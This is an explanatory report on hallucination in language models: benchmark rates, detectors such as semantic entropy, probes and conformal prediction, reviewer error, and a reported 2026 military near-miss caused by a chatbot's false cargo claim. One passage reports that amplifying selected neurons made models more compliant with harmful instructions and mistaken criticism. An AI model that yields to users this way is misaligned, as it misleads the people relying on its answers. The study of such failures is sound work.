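*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. On ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the model gave a wrong answer to 12.1% of questions and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If its other answers were correct, about 27% of its definite answers were wrong. A user who looked only at the 12.1% figure would underestimate the error rate of the model's definite answers on this test by more than half.

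### Summaries of a source

The company Vectara tests how faithfully models report a document they have been given, which recall tests don't measure. It has models summarise documents and uses a classifier to find summaries that the source doesn't support. CodingFleet, a blog that compared results in mid-2026, gives the rate of unsupported summaries as 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, the smallest of the three models.

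These figures are shares of summaries, so they aren't comparable with a rate per question or per claim. A summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as one that is mostly invented. The classifier is also a predictive model, and its errors matter more when the true rate is only a few per cent.

### Have rates fallen?

The best models have improved at factual recall. In November 2025, the highest net score on the AA-Omniscience benchmark was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only two other models scored above zero. The rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, the highest score on the same version of the benchmark was 44.

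Some of this progress came from greater knowledge. The highest accuracy rose from 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first, to 67% in September. Some models now also abstain much more often. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a hallucination rate of 91% for that model, far above the 4% and 11% for the two Gemini 4 models. Those figures come from different versions of the test, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models got right, and these have little effect on a rate that counts only the questions a model missed.

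An organisation that replaces one language model with a newer one can't assume that the error rate will fall. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports that o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses on a 2025 test called PersonQA, about three times as often as the older o1. On prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, according to Aigazine. The rate rose to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

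The summary results cover a single period, so they don't show a trend.

### Invented microbes and medical questions

General tests can miss weaknesses in a specialist field. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 bacterial species that don't exist. The names were pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), invented Latin (*Solispira lumina*), or a real genus or species name combined with an invented one (*Mycobacterium ferrum*). The models could rate their knowledge as limited, moderate or extensive, and were told to answer "NA" if the species wasn't real.

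The models claimed some knowledge of the invented species in 33.6% of the 11,399 responses. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that can run on a laptop. It was 2.5% for GPT-5 and 4% for Grok 4. The average therefore depends heavily on how many small and old models the researchers included (the models date from 2023 to 2025), and a laboratory can learn little from it about the one model it uses.

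The wording of the instructions also affected the results. With short instructions, Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species. Longer instructions that defined each level of knowledge reduced this to 74%.

The test counts a claim to know about a species as a failure, even if the model states no false fact about it. A model can also score well by denying knowledge too readily. When Münch and colleagues asked about real species, GPT-5-nano answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models, so its 0.5% came partly from a general tendency to answer "NA".

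Recognising an invented name is also a different skill from answering correctly about a real species. The researchers measured the second skill with balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy over the possible answers so that common answers don't dominate. The models averaged 89.8% on whether a species forms spores, but only 53.0%, barely better than chance, on whether it forms biofilms (layers of bacteria that stick to surfaces such as catheters).

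There is less empirical evidence from medicine than the number of publications suggests. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, identified 2,051 records and kept 21 sources, of which only five were empirical. They note that varying definitions of hallucination also make it hard to estimate how common it is.

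One of the five, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), compared general models with specialised medical models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 97.9%, while the specialised MedGemma scored 61.9%. The researchers attributed more than 64% of hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that holds for newer models, a recall test such as AA-Omniscience would miss a large part of the problem in medicine. Of the doctors surveyed, 91.8% said they had come across AI hallucinations, but this doesn't show how often hallucinations occur, because a doctor who had seen only one would also say yes.

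None of the five studies tested speech transcription, translation or notes drafted from a consultation, so their results can't be used as error rates for those tasks.

### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

Most hallucination rates weight every falsehood equally. On AA-Omniscience, for example, a wrong publication year and a wrong dose each count as one error, although only the wrong dose is likely to injure anyone.

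In another study from Heydari and Alavi's review, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight AI systems on cases from four clinical pharmacy scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that a patient's diagnosis was inconsistent with the patient's sex, so a high overall score can hide a dangerous mistake. Three-quarters of the systems missed contraindications, which are reasons why a patient must not take a drug. Hallucination rates do not count such omissions, because leaving out a contraindication is not a false statement, but an answer that omits one can still lead to harm. The sample of cases was small, so the ranking may not be reliable.

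Speech transcription has a similar difficulty because its usual measure, the word error rate, counts every mistake equally. The rate is the number of words the software changed, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. In a 200-word dictation, a single mistake gives a rate of 0.5%, whether the software wrote "a" for "the" or dropped "no" from "no chest pain". A translation that loses the "not" in "do not take with alcohol" also scores nearly as well as the correct one if the score depends on how many words match.

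To measure dangerous errors, someone with the right expertise has to judge what could happen if a reader acted on each mistake, including omissions. Suppose 1% of the claims in a set of medical notes are false and a doctor rates one in 20 of those as dangerous. Then 0.05% of all the claims, or one in 2,000, are dangerously false. Even at that rate, dangerous errors can add up over the many claims in a day's notes.

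### Many claims in one document

If each claim in a 40-claim document has a 1% chance of being false and errors are independent, the document has a 33% chance of containing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.99^40).

| False claims | 10 claims | 40 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |

For a 40-claim document to have less than a 1% chance of containing a falsehood, no more than about one claim in 4,000 could be false. At the dangerous error rate of 0.05% from the example above, about 2% of such documents would contain a dangerous error. A hospital that produced 500 of them a day would produce about ten with a dangerous error.

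Errors in a document are often not independent. If a model misreads a patient's age, several later statements may also be wrong. At a given error rate, this clustering concentrates false claims in fewer documents. If 1% of claims are false and each document contains 40 claims, the share of documents with at least one false claim could be as low as 1%, if every claim in the affected documents is false, or as high as 40%, if no document has more than one.

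Aigazine reports that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If errors were independent and all major, seven or eight claims per response would produce the 5.8% rate. Many responses probably contain more claims than that, so either the errors cluster or many of them are minor.

### From a benchmark to a workplace

A workplace's error rate depends on how often its staff ask questions the model can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of these questions that it answers wrongly. If Claude Fable 5.1 kept its rate of about 70% in a clinic where it could answer 98% of questions correctly, it would answer about 70% of the remaining 2% wrongly, or 1.4% of all questions. In a rare-disease clinic where it could answer only 30% correctly, it would answer about 49% of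 all questions wrongly. The 70% rate could also change, because a model may abstain more readily in some subjects than in others.

Benchmarks can overstate or understate how often models state falsehoods in ordinary work. Conversations that users have flagged are harder than most, and so are the questions left in AA-Omniscience after the easy ones were removed. But OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are the best results across all reasoning settings, and OpenAI notes that its research set-up can give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

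Access to documents can matter more than the choice of model. In a urology study included in Heydari and Alavi's review, Sriram and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and access to relevant documents outperformed a newer Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no such access. The test had only 150 questions, but it suggests that a model's score without documents poorly predicts how well it will perform when given a hospital's own guidelines.

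Summarizing supplied documents is also a different task from answering from memory. In CodingFleet's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, but a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.5 on Vectara's summarization test. A hospital that chose Opus 4.7 for its recall score could therefore get more unsupported statements in its discharge summaries than if it had chosen GPT-5.5.

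## Can a wrong output be recognised before anyone acts on it?

Any model a hospital chooses will produce some wrong output, and a false sentence usually reads just like a true one. Software that looks for errors therefore has to check something other than the wording, such as the numbers the model computes internally or the answers it gives when asked the same question again.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

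Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers or declines a question. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how they affect one another. One group of features, active by default, leads to a refusal. If the question is about someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal. If it is about "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to the model, the refusal stays in place.

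The researchers tested this account by forcing the "known answer" features on, and the model quite consistently produced the claim that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also misfire by itself when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The same could happen with a drug whose name is common in the training text if that text rarely gives its dose for newborns.

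Other researchers found similar signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The signals they identified in the base model also controlled refusals in the assistant version, which suggests that post-training reuses something the base model already has. It is uncertain how far these findings extend to current models. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to interpret the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

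### Neurons that predict hallucination

A practical detector needs a signal that software can read without hours of human work. Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) looked for one in individual neurons, the simple units that make up a network. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six open models, measured how much each neuron contributed to each answer, and fitted a classifier to predict the errors from as few neurons as possible. The classifier used fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

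The classifier correctly judged 70% to 84% of trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, its accuracy was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43%, worse than chance, for Llama 3.1 8B. A detector that works on one model can therefore fail on a smaller model from the same family.

When Gao and colleagues then amplified the selected neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, agree with mistaken criticism and follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user rather than factual error itself.

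Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two models with 4 billion parameters. Detection still worked, but less well on some types of question. For the general-purpose model, the AUROC (the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one) was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. They trained the detector only on questions that the model got right ten times out of ten or not at all, which probably makes the two groups easier to separate.

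There was much less support for the idea that hallucination has its own neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected for the general-purpose model, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection. When several neurons are active together, this kind of classifier keeps one more or less arbitrarily and drops the rest. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. The neurons seem useful for detecting errors, but developers probably couldn't fix the errors by removing them.

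### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy needs no access to a model's internals. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how spread out the groups are. Suppose ten answers about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib include six that name KRAS G12C, three that name G12D and one that names G12V. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy in bits is

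−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| all ten agree | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 1.30 |
| all ten differ | 3.32 |

A hospital would choose a threshold, say 0.8 bits, and withhold any answer above it.

The grouping step matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. A language model or a smaller classifier puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The software put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty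 Estimation in Large Language Models* that the groups can also depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Their variant lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and they report that it is more stable when there are few samples.

In the original tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. These tests used models that are now old, such as LLaMA 2.

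Longer texts take more work to check. The researchers split biographies into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. A 40-claim discharge summary would need at least 120 extra answers, and generating them may take too long for a doctor waiting to send a patient home.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for clinical work, partly because it requires no retraining. The method would catch the sotorasib error, but its main weakness, shown in the first row of the table, is that ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong.

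### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To train one, researchers give the model questions paired with correct or incorrect answers, record the activations at the last token, and fit the probe to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes on a model's activations could detect wrong answers. It covered 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. On the four models where the researchers also tried semantic entropy, it scored only 0.55 to 0.60, while the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it consistently, so there is little sign of the error in its answers, though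 apparently there still is in its activations.

This advantage depends on the questions. On three sets of more ordinary questions, asking one model whether an answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as reading its activations. In the original semantic-entropy study, a classifier trained on internal activations averaged 0.69, below semantic entropy's 0.79, and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

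Cho and colleagues found the same weakness. Probes trained only on the misconception questions had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets. On one set with a different format, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the probes tended to rate false answers as more likely to be true than true ones. Retraining on that set raised the AUROC to 0.99, so the information was present but the original probe had used it wrongly. Training on several sets raised the AUROC on unfamiliar sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for most post-trained models.

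These results come from answers that the researchers supplied, so they don't show how well a probe would judge text that the model wrote freely, which a probe in a hospital would have to do. A hospital that uses a model through a company's website usually can't read the model's activations, so it would depend on the company to supply the probe.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes much less computation. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. Among the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence, 32% were wrong.

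The ranking was therefore useful, but the percentages were not accurate. Among the remaining answers, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so a user who asked for 90% confidence could not have relied on getting 90% accuracy.

Zong and colleagues also tried prompts that gave the score for each outcome (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know") and included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With GPT-5 mini, this method reduced the average gap to about 15 points but selected slightly worse answers, 36% of which were wrong. With the two other models, it selected better answers than stated confidence alone did.

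### Checking claims against documents

Software can check an output against documents from outside the model. It splits the output into claims, searches a trusted collection for passages about each one, and uses a classifier to decide whether the passages support the claim. If the search finds nothing relevant, the claim is unsupported but could still be true, so a person has to check it or the software has to remove it.

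Many systems give the model relevant documents before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, but the model can still misreport them. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B questions and relevant documents, and measured its confidence in each answer by the average probability of the words. On average, confidence differed from accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 80%. The software therefore also needs to compare the finished answer with the documents.

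The comparison will produce false alarms. Suppose 1% of claims are false, and the checker flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. In 100 documents of 40 claims each, it flags 36 false claims and 198 true ones, so about 15% of its flags are correct. Doctors could stop reading the flags because most are wrong, just as nurses stop answering sepsis alarms.

### Errors that look certain

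These methods have the most trouble detecting a wrong answer that a model gives every time. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations that semantic entropy rated as certain, and found more of them when sampling was less random. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that the usual link between low entropy and safer answers reversed for questions about citations. It recommends looking citations up.

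Some wrong answers may be recognisable because the model gives different answers when sampled repeatedly. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the point at which nine open models settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, the correct answer had a probability of at least 20% at that point, so ten samples would probably include it at least once. In the remaining cases the correct answer was less likely, and if nearly all the probability was on a single wrong answer, more sampling would mostly repeat it.

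Kim and colleagues retested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two models. They gave each model about 30 rewordings of every question and sorted the wrong answers into errors that some rewording corrected, errors that persisted across all rewordings, and cases where the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. The detection methods gave their highest scores to the uncertain cases and performed poorly on persistent errors. This casts doubt on published accuracy figures that combine all three, because a detector can score well just by flagging openly hedged answers.

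Persistent errors were also the hardest to correct, even with outside knowledge. Internal signals identified them better than the models' outputs did, which fits the results for probes on misconceptions. A hospital could run a smaller version of the test to find out which kind of error its own model makes, since about ten rewordings per question gave nearly the same classification as 30.

Systems that search for documents only when the model is uncertain are also prone to confident errors. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes such a system and acknowledges that it skips the search when the model has firmly learned a misconception. Skipping the search saves time on easy questions, but for a drug dose it would be safer to search every time.

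### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. It starts with calibration cases, which are past cases that have known answers and were not used in training. Suppose a hospital has 999 of them and wants the set to miss the right diagnosis for at most 5% of patients.

For each of 999 past patients, software calculates a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the cut-off. If a new patient comes from the same population, her score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the others, so it has a 95% chance of being in the lowest 950, at or below the cut-off. In general, with n calibration cases and an error target of α, the cut-off is the score in position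 (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 22% for heart failure and 8% for a blood clot in the lung gets a set containing pneumonia and heart failure. A patient with 96% for pneumonia gets a set containing only pneumonia.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model gets a higher cut-off and therefore larger sets. A set with every possible diagnosis is always right but gives the doctor no information.

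A language model has no fixed list of answers, but the same method can remove doubtful claims from a document. Experts mark the false claims in 999 documents, and each document's score is the highest confidence that the model gave to any of its false claims (zero if it has none). Software then deletes from each new document every claim with a confidence at or below the 950th smallest of these scores. At least 95% of new documents from the same source will have no false claims left. If the model often gives false claims high confidence, the cut-off will be high and the software will delete most of the true claims too.

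### What the 95% leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over patients and possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration cases, the actual rate for one hospital's cut-off will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

A method that meets its target on average can still fail for every patient in a particular group. Suppose 5% of patients have a blood clot in the lung, and the model gives all of them a low probability of having one. If the prediction sets leave out the clot for all of these patients but are right for everyone else, 95% of the sets still include the right diagnosis. If the share of patients with clots later rises to 15%, only 85% will. This is a distribution shift, and no one could detect it from the sets alone.

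A hospital can reduce the first problem by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis or ward. Each group needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 5% error target, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Groups without their own cut-off still have no guarantee. After a shift in the data, the hospital needs new calibration cases.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to patients with only one diagnosis in their set, for whom a hospital might act automatically. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, which is wrong for 48 of them, and the other 400 get larger sets, which miss the right diagnosis for two. The overall error rate is 5%, but it is 8% among the patients with a single diagnosis. A hospital that plans to act on those diagnoses has to measure their error rate separately.

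### Passing cases to people

With any of these methods, a stricter threshold usually means fewer errors but also fewer cases handled automatically. The table shows three ways of using GPT-5 mini on PopQA, with figures calculated from the rates Zong and colleagues report.

| Per 100 questions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 |
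| Filtered by stated confidence | 38.2 | 18.2 | 43.6 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 |

Compared with no special instructions, the confidence filter removes about 34 wrong answers but also seven right ones. The instruction to say "I don't know" removes another 12 wrong answers and about 16 more right ones. Even then, 22% of the remaining answers are wrong. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B withheld nearly all its answers, so each model needs to be tested separately.

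Withholding an answer reduces errors overall only if whoever takes over makes fewer errors on those cases than the model would. Switching from the confidence filter to the "I don't know" instruction withholds answers in about 27 more cases per 100 and avoids about 12 model errors. If people got more than about 43% of those extra cases wrong, the switch would increase total errors. An error rate that high is unlikely for a pharmacist with time and a reference book, but more likely for a tired doctor who has neither.

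The number of cases also matters. At a hospital with 500 questions a day, the confidence filter would send about 218 to staff, who would need nearly 11 hours to review them at three minutes each. If the hospital has staff for only half of that work, it needs a better detector or fewer uses for the model, because a lower threshold would let more errors through.

When the software withholds an answer, the case needs to reach someone qualified to decide it while there is still time to act, along with the original records and the reason no answer was given. The process also needs a safe default if nobody responds. For a doubtful drug order, the default could be to hold the order unless a delay is more dangerous than the likely mistake.

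The hospital can check whether the software is withholding the right cases by making the model give its best guess on the withheld questions, as Zong and colleagues did. With GPT-5 mini, the confidence filter withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. The other 34% of wrong answers went through with high stated confidence. Staff who review only withheld cases will miss errors like these, so they also need to check a random sample of the answers the software lets through.

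## How does a wrong output become a wrong decision?

An error that the software fails to catch does harm only when someone acts on it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described how the US military nearly acted on such an error that spring, during the war with Iran. A report circulated across the military with a chatbot's false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

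### The ship's manifest

An analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's special forces, asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (the list of its cargo). The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it public information and classified signals intelligence from intercepted communications. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says the system itself combined public sources with classified material from government databases. Either way, the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

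Four unnamed people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

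CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Many other outlets ran the story, but they retold CNN's account and did not independently confirm it. They also disagree on details. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the analyst did not detect the error, while TechRadar's *It almost started a war* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew.

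Without the manifest, it is also hard to say what kind of error this was. The chatbot may have invented an item that the manifest didn't list. Or it may have read the list correctly but drawn a bad conclusion from an ambiguous entry, such as industrial equipment that can also be used in weapons work. The intercepted communications could have been misleading too. The best way to catch the false claim about the cargo would have been different in each case.

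### Where someone could have stopped it

The error passed through several hands before anyone noticed it.

| Stage | What happened | A check that could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest, item by item |
| Drafting | AI put the finding into the standard format | The report says which claims came from AI and what evidence supports them |
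| Release | The report circulated across the military | A colleague reads the underlying intelligence before the report goes out |
| Planning | The military prepared to board | Commanders ask for evidence from a separate source |
| Last review | Officials examined the report and stopped the operation | This check worked |

Some of these checks may have taken place and failed, since nobody has said publicly which procedures the military applied.

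The drafting stage probably did more damage than it seems to. An analyst who reads a claim in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot, but a reader who sees the same claim in a formal report has no such warning. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. Using AI again to draft the report added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the claim look better supported than it was.

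The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose an AI assistant drafts a clinic letter that wrongly gives a patient's dose of a blood thinner as 10 mg instead of 5 mg, and a tired doctor signs it. The next doctor finds the dose in the signed letter and copies it into the admission notes. A pharmacist who checks the prescription against the notes will find they agree. The false dose now appears in two documents, and neither shows that it came from a language model.

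Working conditions also made checking less likely. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that officials described pressure to produce intelligence faster, and that several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and they share no standard for verifying the output. One source said the military had "no real guidance" on how human oversight of AI targeting would protect civilians or its own troops.

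The safeguard worked in this case, because people found the mistake and no one boarded the ship. But one success is little evidence of how often such checks work. Officials may have looked again only because boarding a Chinese ship was so dangerous, and they might have acted on a false claim with smaller consequences. One source told CNN that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Journalists are also less likely to hear about mistakes that nobody catches.

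### When the data are old

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US senators demanded investigations into two reported failures, the ship case and a US strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, cites public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. The material the senators released does not independently establish this, so AI's part in the Minab strike remains unproven.

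If the reports are right, the cause was quite different from a hallucination. Suppose a ten-year-old map marks a building as a barracks, but the building has since become a clinic. A system that reads the map and answers "barracks" has reported its source accurately, so comparing the answer with the map won't reveal the error. Nor will a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers, because the system will answer "barracks" every time. The useful check is to find out how old the map is and look at a recent photograph of the site.

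A person reading the same map would make the same mistake, so replacing the AI with a human analyst would not help. Software can make the problem worse if it presents a target's location and type without the date of the underlying data. In medicine, an assistant can similarly summarise last year's medication list perfectly and still tell a doctor that a patient takes a drug she stopped in March.

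### What a reviewer lets through

Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong and a person reviews every output. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the errors that remain make up 1% of all outputs. If the reviewer catches only 40%, they make up 3%, so three times as many errors reach a decision even though the system is the same.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors that get through, as a share of all outputs |
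|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 40% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% |

A more accurate system can therefore lead to more wrong decisions. If an organisation replaces a system that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers relax and catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the share of outputs that are wrong and go uncaught rises from 1% to 1.2%. The new system reduces that share only if reviewers catch more than half of its errors. That may be difficult, because they now see an error once in every 50 outputs instead of once in every 20, and long runs of correct output give them less reason to check carefully.

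Reviewers also overrule correct outputs. In the first example, 95 of 100 outputs are correct. If the reviewer catches four of the five errors but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct outputs, the review removes four mistakes and adds almost five. The organisation would have done slightly better with no review. This assumes that every needless overruling leads to a wrong decision, which is too pessimistic if the reviewer looks up the answer when in doubt.

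Even a low error rate can affect many decisions when a military uses AI at scale. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If the total was only 10 million, and one answer in a thousand ends up in a document that someone acts on, that is 10,000 answers. If 5% of those are wrong, there are 500 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let 100 through, and reviewers who catch 40% let 300 through. The share of answers that leads to action is a guess, and most prompts probably concern office work.

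The senators want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Review alone is very unlikely to achieve this. To cut a 5% error rate to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to catch 99.8% of the errors. It seems more realistic to accept that some false reports will circulate and to require people to check the original evidence before taking a step that can't be undone, such as boarding a ship or giving a drug.

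### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It affects the catch rate because a reviewer who reads the output first doesn't judge the case from scratch. Someone who opens a manifest after reading "nuclear components" will look for entries that fit, and an ambiguous pump or valve may be enough to convince them that the label is right.

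Researchers can measure how advice affects decisions by randomly assigning clinicians to judge the same cases with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. The no-advice group is essential because, if clinicians get half of the cases right after wrong advice, the advice did harm only if clinicians without it get more than half right.

Suppose such an experiment gave the following results (the numbers are invented).

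| Advice | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Correct | 92% |
| Wrong | 50% |

Wrong advice lowers these clinicians' accuracy by 30 percentage points, which is a severe automation bias. Whether they should use the system still depends on how often it is wrong. If its advice is correct for a share a of patients, their accuracy in percent is 92a + 50(1 − a), or 50 + 42a. This exceeds the 80% they achieve without the system when a is above about 71%. Their accuracy is about 90% with a system that is right 95% of the time, but about 75% with one that is right 60% of the time.

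Strong automation bias can therefore coexist with a large overall benefit. An experiment on automation bias needs many cases of wrong advice, so the experimenter may make half of all the advice wrong. At that rate the clinicians above would score 71%, and the system would appear to harm patients even if it helps them in ordinary use. In a trial on 200 ordinary patients, a system that is right 95% of the time would give clinicians wrong advice on only about ten, too few to show how they respond to it.

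The average also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. For every 100 patients, correct advice from the 95% system leads to about 11 additional correct diagnoses, and wrong advice causes one or two mistakes that the clinicians wouldn't have made alone. This assumes that the cases the system gets wrong are no harder than others for the clinicians. If the system's mistakes are mostly about rare diseases, patients with those diseases suffer most of the harm, and they could do worse than they would without the system.

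An organisation can reduce automation bias by asking reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the system's. This takes up the time that the system was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse. An easier rule to follow is that whoever approves a claim must point to the passage in the original record that supports it. An analyst following this rule would have had to find the nuclear components in the manifest. If the chatbot had invented them, the analyst would have found no passage to point to, but the rule would have worked less well if the chatbot had misread an ambiguous entry.

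Organisations can also measure their reviewers' catch rate by planting wrong outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. They have to remove any that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a dose a thousand times too high may miss one that is double the correct amount.

### A second model as the reviewer

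Having a model check the output is faster than human review. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors together miss only 4% if the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as it is to catch any other error, but this condition doesn't hold when a model checks its own work.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Sixty are accidents of random sampling that another run would usually avoid. The other 40 are misconceptions that the model repeats every time. Each time the model rechecks its answers, it catches 90% of the remaining accidents and none of the misconceptions.

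| Number of checks | Errors left, same model | Errors left if the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 41 | 21 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 |

One check removes more than half of the errors, so it looks effective. A developer who measured only that check, and assumed each additional one would remove the same share of the remaining errors, would expect three checks to leave ten errors. They would actually leave 40, and further checks would remove none of these.

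A model from another company is likely to be a better checker, but it is not fully independent either. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake common in that text can end up in all of them. If the checking model also reads the first model's reasoning, it may make the same reasoning error.

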